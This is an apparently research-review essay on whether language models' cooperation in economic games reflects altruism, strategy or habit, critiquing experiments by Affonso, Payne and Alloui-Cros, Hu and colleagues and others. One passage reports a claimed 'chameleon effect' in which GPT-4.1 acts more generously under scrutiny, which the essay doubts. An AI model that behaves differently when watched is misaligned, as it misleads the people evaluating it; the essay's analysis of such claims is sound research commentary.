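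Cooperation also fell sharply in another version, where each model met a randomly chosen partner every round and could see that partner's recent record. The average score was 0.321, and it dropped to 0.227 when the record also covered what the partner's earlier partners had done. A player with a fixed α would treat a stranger as well as a familiar partner. A selfish player could still have a reason to cooperate, since future partners would see its record, but the models responded little to this incentive. They even cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record yet.

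### The tenth of ten rounds

None of these repeated games had a known last round, so they can't show what a model does when it has nothing left to gain. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers, mostly in ten-round games. The prompts stated the number of rounds and included the full history, so the models could tell which round was last. The example prompt in the paper gives the rules and payoffs but sets no goal.

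Three models illustrate the range of results. The last two columns show how often each cooperated after its partner had cooperated or defected in the previous round:

| Model | Round 1 | Round 10 | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99–100% | 56.9% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 0.0% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | under 2.7% | under 2.7% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

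The paper's opening figure labels the round-by-round results as coming from the prisoner's dilemma, but the endgame analysis pools several ten-round games, including public goods games. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro played only against fixed strategies, such as tit-for-tat and always defecting, with one trial for each combination of game and strategy.

Affonso suggests that cooperation is a "terminal value" for the Claude models, meaning that they cooperate for its own sake and not to earn more later. He supports this by noting that their written reasoning refers to fairness and mutual benefit even in the last round. But he acknowledges that the models may simply not be inclined to apply backward induction when deciding whether to cooperate.

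That alternative needs refining, because backward induction matters only for the earlier rounds. To defect in round 10, a selfish player just has to notice that no rounds remain. Opus 4.6 may have overlooked the ending, or it may have noticed and cooperated anyway. Gemini 3 Pro stopped cooperating completely in that round, so the prompt contained enough information to notice the ending, but this doesn't show that Opus used that information.

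Opus cooperated after 92.8 percent of its partners' cooperative moves and after only 4.5 percent of their defections. If about 59 percent of its partners had cooperated in round 9, these rates alone would produce about 57 percent cooperation in round 10. The observed figure may therefore mean that Opus reciprocated in round 10 just as it did in earlier rounds. Affonso's main text does not report how many partners cooperated in round 9, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

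Simple altruism explains these responses poorly. At the standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs, an altruist who cooperates with cooperators should also cooperate with defectors, which Opus almost never did. If Opus has a terminal value here, it is more likely to be reciprocity, or a norm of returning cooperation, than the partner's welfare.

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than 54 percent of cases through round 9, then stopped completely in round 10. Affonso compares this to the reputation model of Kreps and colleagues. A simpler explanation also fits, because the best reply to a tit-for-tat or grim-trigger program is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth. The last-round defections don't show that the model's α is zero, since a mildly altruistic player would defect too.

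### A misleading human average

Across all rounds, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Opus 4.6. Affonso compares these rates with a human average of about 37 percent, near the middle of the models' range. However, the human figure comes from single-round prisoner's dilemmas, while the models played repeated games.

Repetition alone can account for a difference of that size. In Cooper and colleagues' experiment, it raised students' cooperation by at least 30 percentage points. Compared with people in repeated games, Opus looks less exceptional and GPT-5 Nano even less cooperative. Affonso's experiment also did not measure what each model would do in a single round.

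His last-round comparison is better matched. People typically cooperate 10 to 20 percent of the time in the final round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, well below Opus's 56.9 percent. But people's partners have often defected by then, whereas some of the programs Opus faced keep cooperating until the end. A fairer comparison would include only last-round choices made after the partner had cooperated.

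Sampling error is a smaller concern. The cooperation analysis includes between 56 and 616 trials per model, with fewer for models that played each combination only once. With 60 trials, a rate of 57 percent would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, which is large but too small to explain the difference from Gemini's 0 percent.

### When the next round becomes unlikely

Another way to test for strategic cooperation is to make the future shorter without naming a last round. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered models in prisoner's dilemma tournaments alongside ten hand-written strategies. The prompt gave the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, stated the chance that the match would end after each round, and set the goal of maximising total score. The table shows how often two of the models cooperated, next to what a selfish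 player should do with a grim-trigger partner:

| Chance of ending | δ | Selfish player | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | Cooperates | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 0.75 | Cooperates | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 0.25 | Defects | 2% | 96% |

Gemini almost stopped cooperating when the games were too short to reward cooperation. Most of its cooperation in the longer games therefore looks strategic, which is to be expected given the goal in its prompt.

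GPT-4o-mini is harder to interpret. For an altruist to cooperate with a grim-trigger partner at δ = 0.25, its α has to be fairly high. A player with an α above 1/4 would keep helping the partner even after the partner had started to punish it, and would value each of those rounds at 5α. Cooperating from the start is worthwhile if

3(1 + α)/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + 5αδ/(1 − δ)

At δ = 0.25, this requires an α of at least 3/7, or about 0.43. GPT-4o-mini might put that much weight on its partner's score, but the prompt instructed it to maximise its own. It may equally have cooperated by default, without accounting for the chance that the game would end.

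Payne and Alloui-Cros write that its cooperation rate "skyrocketed" in the shortest games, but the rise from 87 to 96 percent may only reflect a larger share of first moves, which are made before any partner has defected. When a match has a 75 percent chance of ending after each round, it lasts 1.33 rounds on average, so about three-quarters of all moves are first moves. At a 10 percent chance, only about one move in ten is. A model that always starts by cooperating and sometimes retaliates would therefore seem more cooperative in shorter matches without changing its behaviour.

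The evidence from the shortest games is also limited. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament once, in five phases, and after each phase the higher-scoring players gained copies at the expense of the others. GPT-4o-mini had no copies left after the second phase of the 75 percent tournament, so its 96 percent cooperation rate is based on only about 120 decisions, estimated from the expected match length.

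Tewolde and colleagues seem to reach a different conclusion about the future, but their results don't show that the models ignored it. In their repeated prisoner's dilemma, average payoffs were 1.86, 1.77 and 1.84 at δ values of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, where full cooperation pays 2. All three settings favour cooperation, because a selfish player with a grim-trigger partner needs a δ of only 0.5 to cooperate in this game. To distinguish strategic from habitual cooperation, a test has to cross that threshold, as the 75 percent tournament did.

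### One round or six in a trust game

*Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025) compared single and repeated play directly, but with chatbots that are now old. The researchers questioned ChatGPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard on their websites between November 2023 and January 2024. The sender and receiver each started with 12 points. The sender could pass on 0, 4, 8 or 12 points, which the experimenters tripled, and the receiver could return any amount.

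The players played one round, six rounds, or up to six rounds with a one-in-six chance of stopping after each. Ou and colleagues compared the results with those of an earlier experiment with 82 women. The default prompts did not tell the models what to care about, which avoids a complication in the tournaments, where the models were told to maximise points.

In the single-round game, people and all three models sent about half of their points. People returned an average of 17 percent of the points they held, while the models returned between 23 and 32 percent. Each model played both roles, so these return rates affect how to interpret what the models sent. If a sender gives 8 points, which are then tripled, the receiver holds 36 in total. Returning 17 percent gives the sender about 6 points back, a loss of 2. Returning 32 percent, roughly ChatGPT-4's rate, gives the sender about 11.5 points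 back, a profit of 3.5, so a selfish sender who predicted that return would also have sent the points.

People sent and returned more when the game was repeated. ChatGPT-4 and Bard still sent about half in the first of six rounds, while Claude increased its transfer from about half to over 60 percent. Claude's increase disappeared in the version that could end early, which suggests it wasn't a stable response to having more rounds.

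The models also responded little to earlier rounds. When a receiver returned 10 percentage points more, human senders raised their next transfer by about 14 points. The corresponding change was 0.3 points for ChatGPT-4, −0.5 for Bard and −2.3 for Claude, so Claude tended to send slightly less after a generous return.

Instructions had a larger effect than repetition. Ou and colleagues also asked the models to play as selfish or unselfish individuals. Changing the type of game had only 18 percent as much effect on the share sent as changing this role did, and almost no effect on the share returned.

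The procedure may have hidden some adaptation. In the repeated games, each request had a model play five complete games against itself. A model that produces both players' moves may generate a plausible record of a game without using one player's move to decide the other's. The human senders, in contrast, had to respond to another person's choices.

### When ten rounds are one decision

Some models barely adapt even when they face a separate player. In Affonso's games, GPT-5 Nano cooperated about 2 percent of the time after its partner cooperated and 1 percent after its partner defected. It also defected at nearly the same rate in every round. Ten rounds with this model provide little more information than one, so a researcher who counts them as ten independent observations will overstate the evidence.

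The same problem arises with a model that always cooperates. By the end of a long game, it may have given up many points for its partner just by repeating its first answer. The growing total seems to be stronger evidence of altruism only if something else, such as a partner who never repaid it, would have made the model stop cooperating.

Some language models do adapt, though. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro responded strongly to their partners' moves, and Gemini 2.5 Flash responded to the chance of another round. In Li and Shirado's mixed groups, GPT-4o contributed less as the rounds went on.

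### The same model in different experiments

Results can differ greatly even for one model. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 85 percent of the time in Payne and Alloui-Cros's 10 percent tournament but 28.5 percent of the time in Affonso's games. For GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 88 and 50.3 percent. The experiments differ in several ways that could matter:

| Experiment | Ending | Partners | Goal in the prompt |
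|---|---|---|---|
| Tewolde and colleagues | 20% chance after each round | The six models | Maximise own points |
| Affonso | Usually a known tenth round | Other models and fixed strategies, or fixed strategies alone | None in the example prompt |
| Payne and Alloui-Cros | 10%, 25% or 75% chance after each round | Mostly hand-written strategies | Maximise own score |
| Ou and colleagues | One round, six rounds, or up to six | The model itself | None by default |

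Partners are probably part of the explanation. At least seven of Payne and Alloui-Cros's ten hand-written strategies start by cooperating, so a model that returns cooperation will cooperate often. In Affonso's experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini also played against models that almost always defected. In the tournaments, Gemini 2.5 Flash's cooperation rose from 85 to 92.5 percent when it played mainly against other language models, with the same 10 percent chance of ending.

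This also affects comparisons between models in Affonso's data. Claude's cheaper Haiku models cooperated about 39 percent of the time and its larger models about 70 percent, which Affonso takes as a sign that cooperation grows with capability. But the Haiku models played against other models as well as fixed strategies, while the larger ones played only against fixed strategies, so some of the gap may come from the difference in opponents. The contrast between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Nano is more reliable, since GPT-5 Nano defected whatever its partner did.

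The results for Llama-3.3-70B conflict more sharply. Affonso found that it cooperated after 14.3 percent of its partners' cooperative moves and 22.2 percent of their defections. But when Pal and colleagues asked the same model for its next move after it had defected on a cooperating partner, it cooperated in 49 of 50 trials.

Pal and colleagues asked about a two-player game after a single round, with an unspecified number of rounds to come. Affonso combined results from several games with longer histories and a known ending, and replaced the names of the moves with letters that changed from trial to trial. The model may have found it harder to track which letter meant cooperation, or the known ending may have made it less willing to cooperate. Neither experiment varied these features one at a time, so the cause of the reversal is unknown.

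## Can a test remove the expectation of future rounds?

An experimenter can stop a game after one round, but the player may still act as if more rounds will follow. It may doubt that the encounter is the only one, or it may believe it is and still do what usually works with partners it meets again. Researchers have proposed two explanations of this kind for people's generosity in single-round games, one based on evolution and the other on habits formed during life.

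### Mistaking a long relationship for a short one

Nobody can be certain of never meeting a stranger again. Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) argue in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity* that natural selection should therefore favour people who cooperate even when an encounter is probably the only one. Cooperating with a stranger who never returns wastes one favour, but defecting on one who would have returned many times may lose a whole series of exchanges, which is usually the larger loss.

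The researchers tested this with simulated agents. In each generation, 500 agents played a prisoner's dilemma in pairs. In the main examples, the partner gained 3 points for each point a cooperator gave up, and half of the pairs played only once. Each agent received an unreliable clue about whether its game would be repeated, then either played tit-for-tat or always defected. Agents with more points had more offspring, and the simulation ran for 10,000 generations.

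Agents that concluded they were in a single-round game were wrong 16 percent of the time. They still evolved to cooperate after reaching this conclusion 87 percent of the time when repeated games averaged five rounds, and 96 percent of the time when repeated games averaged ten.

The payoffs explain why. Suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat. In a single round, cooperating earns 2 points instead of 3, a loss of 1. Over five rounds, playing tit-for-tat earns 10 points and always defecting earns 3, so cooperating gains 7. With a 16 percent chance of the five-round game, cooperating gains an average of 0.16 × 7 − 0.84 × 1 = 0.28 points.

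In a second set of simulations, agents always defected if they believed the game had one round, but selection could change how much evidence they needed to believe it. They came to need so much evidence that they cooperated in about 60 percent of true single-round games. The bias towards cooperation can therefore work by changing a player's beliefs about the future or without changing them.

In *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-Shot Cooperation*, Zefferman (2013) objects that the result depends on allowing only two strategies. An agent that defected in the first round had to keep defecting, so one wrong guess ruled out cooperation in every later round. If the agent could start cooperating in the second round, it would lose at most 2 points against tit-for-tat by guessing wrong, and defecting first would be the better choice in the example above. Zefferman ran the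 simulation with strategies that could make amends and forgive a single defection. Single-round cooperation fell well below its starting level in all 750 combinations of settings and almost disappeared in most. The evolutionary explanation therefore works best where cooperation is hard to restore after an initial defection.

### Habits from repeated games

Zefferman favours the view that people learn the norms of their society. *Habits of Virtue* (Peysakhovich and Rand, 2016) tested whether behaviour learned in repeated games carries over to single-round ones.

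In their main experiment, 96 people at a Harvard laboratory first played about 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. One group had a 7/8 chance of another round with the same partner, so games averaged eight rounds and players cooperated at high rates. The other group had a 1/8 chance and a larger reward for defecting on a cooperator, so cooperation didn't pay and was rare. Everyone then made several single-round decisions without knowing how the other players had behaved before. Peysakhovich and Rand also ran a shorter version with 237 online workers:

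| Average share given or returned | After long games | After short games |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator game, laboratory | 22.7% | 9.5% |
| Receiver's repayment in the trust game, laboratory | 33.7% | 22.1% |
| Dictator game, online | 27.4% | 16.5% |

People who had played the long games also expected more repayment from others in the trust game. That expectation can't explain their larger gifts as dictators, because the recipient had no decision to make. In the online version, the recipients had not played the repeated games, so the dictators could not have been rewarding earlier partners. Peysakhovich and Rand conclude that experience probably changed people's sense of appropriate behaviour, although they can't completely rule out changed beliefs about how kind other people are.

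The experiment had no neutral group, so the long games may have raised giving or the short games may have lowered it. People whose partners had treated them well may also have wanted to pass the kindness on to someone else.

The effect was weaker among people who did well on three arithmetic questions with tempting wrong answers. It was clear among the 65 who made at least one mistake but not statistically significant among the 31 who made none. Peysakhovich and Rand take this as a sign that repeated play changes quick, intuitive responses, which people can override by thinking carefully.

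### Could a language model carry a habit over?

These experiments used people and simple simulated agents, so they apply to language models only by analogy. But a model learns from text in which colleagues, neighbours and trading partners usually meet again, and a developer may train it on tasks where helping a partner is rewarded later. Either could make it tend to cooperate even in a single-round test.

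Starting a new conversation would not remove this tendency, because it clears the record of earlier games but doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. To test the idea directly, researchers could follow Peysakhovich and Rand's design by training one copy of a model on long games and another on short ones, then comparing how much each gives in a dictator game.

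### When a model ignores the rounds ahead

A model can also make the opposite mistake and ignore later rounds that do exist. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) had five small open-weight models play 30-round prisoner's dilemmas. The prompt gave the exact number of rounds and told the model to maximise its total score. Yet one model, Qwen3-8B, sometimes compared only the current round's payoffs in its written reasoning. In one example, it let p be the chance that its partner would cooperate, calculated that defecting would earn 4p + 1 points and cooperating 3p, and chose to defect.

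Jung and colleagues then added a sentence reminding the model that the best choice for one round may not produce the highest total over the whole game. They tried this on Qwen and on Llama-3.1-8B, which does not reason at length before answering. The models played with programs. Generous programs always cooperated after the model cooperated, while extortionate programs cooperated only sometimes after the model cooperated and never after it defected.

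| Model | Reminder | Extra cooperation with generous partners | Drop in cooperation after a partner's betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No | 53 points | 93 points |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 80 points | 91 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | −12 points | −28 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | −10 points | −18 points |

(All figures are differences in percentage points. The last column compares the model's cooperation after mutual cooperation with its cooperation after the partner had defected on it.)

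The reminder contained no new facts about the game, but it changed Qwen's behaviour considerably. It probably wasn't just a hint to cooperate, since Qwen's cooperation with the extortionate programs collapsed with or without the reminder. Llama's behaviour hardly changed. The experiment tested only one model of each kind, so it can't show that reasoning models in general respond this way.

Even with the reminder, Qwen did not maximise its total score. Against the harsher extortionate program, always cooperating would earn about 55 points over 30 rounds on average, while always defecting would earn 30. Qwen had no description of that program and may not have worked this out. Its behaviour looks more like reciprocity, which became stronger when the prompt drew attention to the whole game.

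### Stating the horizon and asking about it

The simplest precaution is to state in the prompt that there is one decision, no later contact and no record of the choice. This removes ambiguity such as the "uncertain" future interaction in Li and Shirado's prompts. But as Delton and colleagues point out, an experimenter's assurances may compete with other cues, such as signs that players belong to the same community. Qwen's reasoning also shows that a model may not use the number of rounds even when the prompt states it.

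Jung and colleagues' reminder could serve as a check. In a single-round game, it should make no difference to a player that already takes into account that there are no later rounds. If the reminder makes a model give more, the mention of a future that doesn't exist is affecting the model's choice.

Researchers can also ask the model how likely it is to meet the partner again. They should ask in a separate copy of the conversation, so that the question doesn't influence the choice. They also need to ask how long any further relationship would last, because cooperation can pay even when a second round is unlikely. In the five-round example from Delton and colleagues, an agent that thinks it is in a single-round game has only about a 13 percent chance of playing a second round, but cooperation still pays because a game that does continue will probably last for several more rounds. If the chance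 of continuing were the same after every round, a selfish player would need a δ of at least 1/3 to cooperate.

Asking a model how many rounds it expects can reveal a misunderstanding, but a correct answer doesn't show that the belief guided its choice. In Delton and colleagues' first simulations, the agents believed the game had one round and usually cooperated anyway. A model with a strong habit of cooperating could likewise give the right number of rounds and then ignore it when choosing.

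### Partners who never meet again

Another remedy is to match every player with a new partner each time. This prevents a recipient from repaying the giver directly, but someone else may still repay them. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) study a game in which a donor can give up some points so that a recipient gains more than the donor loses. No pair meets twice, but the recipient can post a public message about the donor's behaviour, and later donors can refuse to help someone with a bad reputation.

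Zhu and colleagues prove that this gossip can sustain helping among selfish players if the game has no known end and the players care enough about later points. If a donor gives up 1 point so that the recipient gets 3, the donor must value a point in the next round at no less than a third of a point now. Without shared information, or with a known last round, selfish players should never help. A test with changing partners therefore also has to rule out reputation as a reason for helping.

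Jung and colleagues' single-round trials suggest that reputation can affect models too. The three reasoning models cooperated 11.6 percentage points more often when the prompt described the choice as public rather than anonymous. For the other two models, the difference was 3.9 points. The anonymous trials had a weakness because most of their prompts displayed the partner's public score, which could signal that choices are usually recorded, despite the assurance that this one would not be.

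Zhu and colleagues prompted models to pursue their own interests in a game with no known end. Without gossip, GPT-4o mini still helped 36 percent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 8 percent, while DeepSeek-V3.1 in chat mode and Llama 4 Maverick never did. Given the prompts, GPT-4o mini's help is hard to explain as good strategy. The model may have carried over a habit of cooperating, or it may have misread the game. Each donor became a recipient in the next round, which a model could easily mistake for repayment.

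### Varying the chance of another round

Lowering δ can expose giving that depends on later rounds. Zhu and colleagues report that reasoning models tend to help only when reputation makes it worthwhile. For such models, the difference in giving between a high-δ game and a single round is a reasonable measure of strategic cooperation.

The giving that remains in a single round is harder to interpret. Peysakhovich and Rand's participants faced the same dictator game with no later rounds, yet they gave different amounts depending on their earlier experience. Varying δ therefore can't separate altruism from habit. If a player never responds to δ, running the test with and without a reminder about the horizon would help show whether the player is ignoring the number.

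### Checking the stated reasons

A model's written reasoning can directly show signs of carry-over. If a model justifies a gift in a single-round game as a way to build trust for later rounds, it has either misunderstood the game or applied a rule from a repeated game.

Simple word counts are less reliable. Jung and colleagues counted words such as "trust" and "mutual", and words such as "defect" and "exploit", in the models' explanations. They report that without added cooperators in the group, the two models not built for reasoning used more cooperative language. But that average comes almost entirely from Gemma. The other model, Llama, used about six times as many defection words as cooperation words. A count also can't distinguish a model that recommends trust from one that warns against it.

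The absence of any mention of reputation is even weaker evidence, because a player can act out of habit without thinking about the future. Stated reasons are most useful for making predictions. Qwen's reasoning suggested that it was considering one round at a time, so Jung and colleagues changed the prompt to address this, and Qwen's behaviour changed as they expected.

### Does a habit of cooperating count as altruism?

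Suppose a model gives away points in a single round, knowing it will get nothing back, and does so only because cooperation was rewarded during its training. This can reasonably be called altruism, because the definition concerns what a player wants, regardless of how it came to want it. Krasnow and Delton (2016), in *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?*, distinguish the pressures that produced a trait from the psychology that resulted. People evolved a taste for rich food because calories were scarce, but someone who enjoys a dessert isn't preparing for a famine. Similarly, selection for beneficial exchange may have produced people who are generous even when they see nothing to gain. If motives that evolved because they were useful didn't count as altruism, a parent's love for a child wouldn't count either.

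But a habit of cooperating need not involve any concern for the recipient. A player can learn that cooperating usually turns out well and then do it automatically, as some people may have done in Duffy and colleagues' games against a computer. In Peysakhovich and Rand's laboratory, people who had played about 50 rounds of games where cooperation didn't pay later gave less than half as much as people who had played games where it did. Giving that depends so heavily on recent incentives may be only a rule of thumb.

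A habit of giving counts as altruism if the player keeps giving when it understands that it will get nothing back, and if its giving depends on how much the recipient gains. How the player acquired the habit doesn't determine whether it is altruistic, and the same is true of a learned even split.

By this standard, Peysakhovich and Rand's result remains open to interpretation, because each unit their dictators gave up always provided the recipient with exactly one unit. In a second experiment, with 122 people, those who had played the long games were also more willing to pay to punish selfish behaviour towards strangers. This suggests they had learned a norm about how people should treat each other, and not just a habit of handing over money, but following such a norm need not involve concern for the recipient.

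## How does the presence of other players change what is measured?

The same contribution to a shared pool can require very different levels of concern for others, depending on how many people benefit from the pool. Other players can also affect what a player expects, whether anyone sees its choice and how much it cares about the recipient. These effects remain even when no single partner can repay the player.

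### More recipients for each token

Suppose that n players share a pool, and each token paid in returns m tokens to every player, including the contributor. Paying in a token then costs the contributor 1 − m and gives the other players m(n − 1) in total. If the contributor puts the same weight α on each of them, contributing is worthwhile when

α ≥ (1 − m) / (m(n − 1))

With four players and m = 0.5, the threshold is 1/3. With ten players and m = 0.3, it is 0.7/2.7, or about 0.26. A player with α = 0.3 would keep everything in the group of four and contribute everything in the group of ten, so equal contributions in these two games don't imply equal concern for others.

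Whether a larger group makes contributing easier depends on what the experimenter holds constant:

| Players | Threshold if each token returns 0.5 to everyone | Threshold if the pool always doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.49 |

If every player receives 0.5 tokens for each token contributed, whatever the group size, then each added player also benefits from a contribution and the contributor loses no more than before. If the pool is always doubled and then shared, the contributor gets back less of its own token as the group grows.

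The formula also assumes that a player values helping nine people nine times as much as helping one. A player who cares about the others' average payoff needs an α of (1 − m)/m instead. That is 1 in the group of four and 2.3 in the group of ten, which reverses the order of the two games. A dictator game with one recipient can't show which kind of concern a player has. An experimenter could find out by adding recipients while keeping the giver's loss and each recipient's gain the same.

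People also respond to the return less than the formula predicts. *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* (2024) compared returns of 0.4 and 0.8 in a game with a single decision. Doubling the return cuts the threshold to a sixth, whatever the size of the group. Yet average contributions were 0.7 percentage points lower at the higher return, a difference well within chance. Players also did not expect significantly more from each other, and some may have matched what they expected others to contribute.

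### What players expect and what they misunderstand

A player with a fixed α has no reason to match others' contributions in this game, yet many people contribute more when they expect others to. Economists often attribute this to reciprocity or fairness, but people who don't understand the game might also copy each other for lack of better information.

Houser and Kurzban (2002), in *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, measured confusion by replacing the other players with computers. In their standard game, 20 students in groups of four had 50 tokens in each of ten rounds, and every token contributed returned half a cent to each member. Another 32 students each played in a group with three computers. They knew the computers' contributions were fixed in advance and saw the computers' total before choosing their own contribution. Contributing could help neither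 them nor any other participant, so this version served as a non-social control for the same decision.

| Share of tokens contributed | With people | With computers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 62% | 46% | 16 points |
| Last round | 51% | 14% | 37 points |
| All ten rounds | 52.8% | 28.6% | 24.2 points |

Houser and Kurzban conclude that confusion accounts for about half of the contributions in the standard game (28.6 out of 52.8). They also conclude that falling confusion can explain the whole decline over the ten rounds, since contributions fell faster with computers than with people.

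Taken literally, their subtraction implies that social giving more than doubled, from 16 to 37 points. People may have warmed to groups that kept contributing. Or other people's changing choices may have made it harder to discover that contributing loses money. Confusion would then have lasted longer in the human groups, and the subtraction would overstate social giving in the later rounds. Houser and Kurzban acknowledge that the computer game may have been easier to understand. They also say the subtraction could understate social giving, because some students may have contributed to save the experimenters money or to avoid looking greedy.

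Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber (2008), in *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments: Comment*, used a different control and reached a less sweeping conclusion. They kept players confused by withholding the information needed to understand the game, then observed how contributions changed as players learned from their earnings. This learning explained 41 percent of the change in the standard game. Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber (2012) added that simple learning can't produce the patterns that economists usually attribute to conditional cooperators.

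Burton-Chellew and West (2013) varied what players knew about each other. According to Live Science, 236 people took part. In one version, players didn't know about the others. They knew only that they could put money into a "black box" and get some back, although their contributions also benefited other people. In the standard version, they knew about the group and saw what the others contributed. In an enhanced version, they also saw what each member received and earned.

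Players contributed about as much to the black box as they did in the standard game, and they contributed less in the enhanced version, where they could see how others benefited. Altruists should have contributed more when they could see those benefits. But the enhanced version also showed players that whoever contributed least earned most, which could teach selfish players how to earn more and discourage people who wanted to help only fellow contributors. Similar average contributions to the black box and the standard game don't prove similar motives, because people may contribute to explore a game they know nothing about and to help others in one they understand.

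Repeated games mix players' responses to each other with their responses to their own earnings, as *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* describes. To separate the two, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, varied whether 616 participants in Switzerland saw other members' choices or their own payoffs. They give more weight to learning, as do Burton-Chellew and West in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, an analysis of 237 published games. Burton-Chellew and West predicted that people would more quickly learn to contribute less in small groups with low returns, where players can see more clearly what their own token did. The number of players can therefore affect how long confusion lasts, as well as the α that contributing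 requires.

Researchers still disagree about how many people misunderstand the game. *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West, 2016) found that people divide into the same types, including apparent conditional cooperators, when they play with computers. Wang and colleagues replied in 2024 with an experiment that required participants to pass a quiz before starting, and reported that at most 4 percent still misunderstood the game.

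Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, point out that 74 percent of participants in one of Wang and colleagues' studies answered incorrectly when asked whether a player's most profitable contribution in one round depends on what the others contribute. It does not, but someone who believes their own choice can influence the others in the same round might think it does. A player can thus calculate the payoffs correctly and still contribute because they wrongly believe they can influence the others, so a comprehension test for a language model should cover influence as well as arithmetic.

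Matching can also be the reverse of what altruism predicts. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) repeated a large human experiment with language models. Each player made one choice per round that applied to all of its neighbours in a network. A player earned 7 points from each neighbour when both cooperated, 10 when it defected and the neighbour cooperated, and nothing otherwise. Compared with defecting, cooperating therefore loses a player 3 points for each neighbour who cooperates and nothing for each who defects. With four neighbours, the α needed to cooperate rises from zero when all four defect to 3/7 when all four cooperate. As in the standard prisoner's dilemma, an altruist with a moderate α should therefore cooperate with defectors and defect against cooperators.

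Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues tested nine models on this game and chose Llama 4, whose average cooperation rate was closest to people's, for the detailed comparison. On a grid where everyone had about four neighbours, people cooperated in 37 percent of rounds on average and Llama 4 in 29 percent. But people differed from one another more than twice as much as copies of the model did, and the model responded differently from people to its neighbours' earlier choices. Making a fifth of the agents choose at random brought the group's behaviour closer to people's in some respects, but not in how agents responded to their neighbours. A group of models can therefore cooperate about as often as people do without having the same mix of expectations and motives.

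### When others can see the choice

*Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether visibility and the expected length of the game affect contributions. It used GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 in 108 groups of ten. Each agent started with 10 tokens and chose what share of its current wealth to contribute in each of ten rounds. The experimenters tripled the pool and divided it equally, so m was 0.3.

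After each round, agents in the anonymous groups saw only the average contribution, while agents in the public groups saw what each member had contributed. Half of the groups knew there would be exactly ten rounds, and the other half expected the game to continue indefinitely. Some groups also included one or two programs that always contributed everything.

Agents initially contributed about 55 percent of their wealth. In the baseline estimate, for anonymous groups without programs, this share fell by 3.1 percentage points per round. Making contributions public offset the fall almost exactly (+3.1 points), as did adding one fully generous program (+2.9). Adding two programs more than offset it (+4.3). GPT-4.1's contributions started highest but fell fastest without the programs, while Gemini's tended to rise as the game went on.

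Hu and colleagues show the results for known and unknown endings side by side but don't separately estimate the difference, so their experiment provides better evidence about the effect of visibility than about the effect of knowing when the game ends. The visibility result also has two possible explanations. In the public groups, each agent could see the others' contributions and knew that they could see its own. It may have contributed to protect its reputation or because it knew who else was contributing. An experimenter could separate these explanations by showing the agent's choice to the others without showing the agent theirs.

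Selfish players also have a reason to contribute early, because wealth carries over and enriching the others increases what they can contribute later. If the other nine keep contributing 55 percent of their wealth, a token contributed in round 8 returns 0.3 tokens immediately and about 1.3 more over the last two rounds, so even a player with α = 0 gains by contributing. Contributing leaves that player worse off only in rounds 9 and 10. The threshold of 0.26 therefore doesn't apply to most of the game, and a high contribution in the early rounds is weak evidence of altruism.

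Hu and colleagues added an eleventh round that avoids this problem. They told each agent that it was playing once with nine strangers, and kept only the summary of its beliefs from the earlier game. DeepSeek contributed about 4 of its 10 tokens, Gemini contributed more, and GPT-4.1 contributed very little. Overall, having played with the generous programs made no significant difference to contributions. This suggests that the programs had changed what agents expected of their group without making the agents more generous in general.

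GPT-4.1 was an exception after playing in public groups with two generous programs. In those groups it contributed more than usual relative to its own prediction of the others' average, and it also contributed more in the final single round with strangers. Hu and colleagues call this a "chameleon effect" and attribute it to a strategic mask that the model wears under scrutiny. But a model that contributed only because others were watching should have stopped in that final round. The belief summary may have left it optimistic about the strangers, or it may have learned a norm from the earlier rounds. The effect appeared in only one combination of conditions, so it needs to be replicated before we can be confident in either explanation.

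### Who receives the help

A single α assumes that a player values every recipient equally. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested whether language models do. It defines welfare regard as a disposition to consider how one's actions might benefit or harm others who may have welfare, for their own sake, which makes it a form of altruism. The study placed five models (Grok 4.3, Kimi K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8) in seven realistic settings, each with another model as the recipient.

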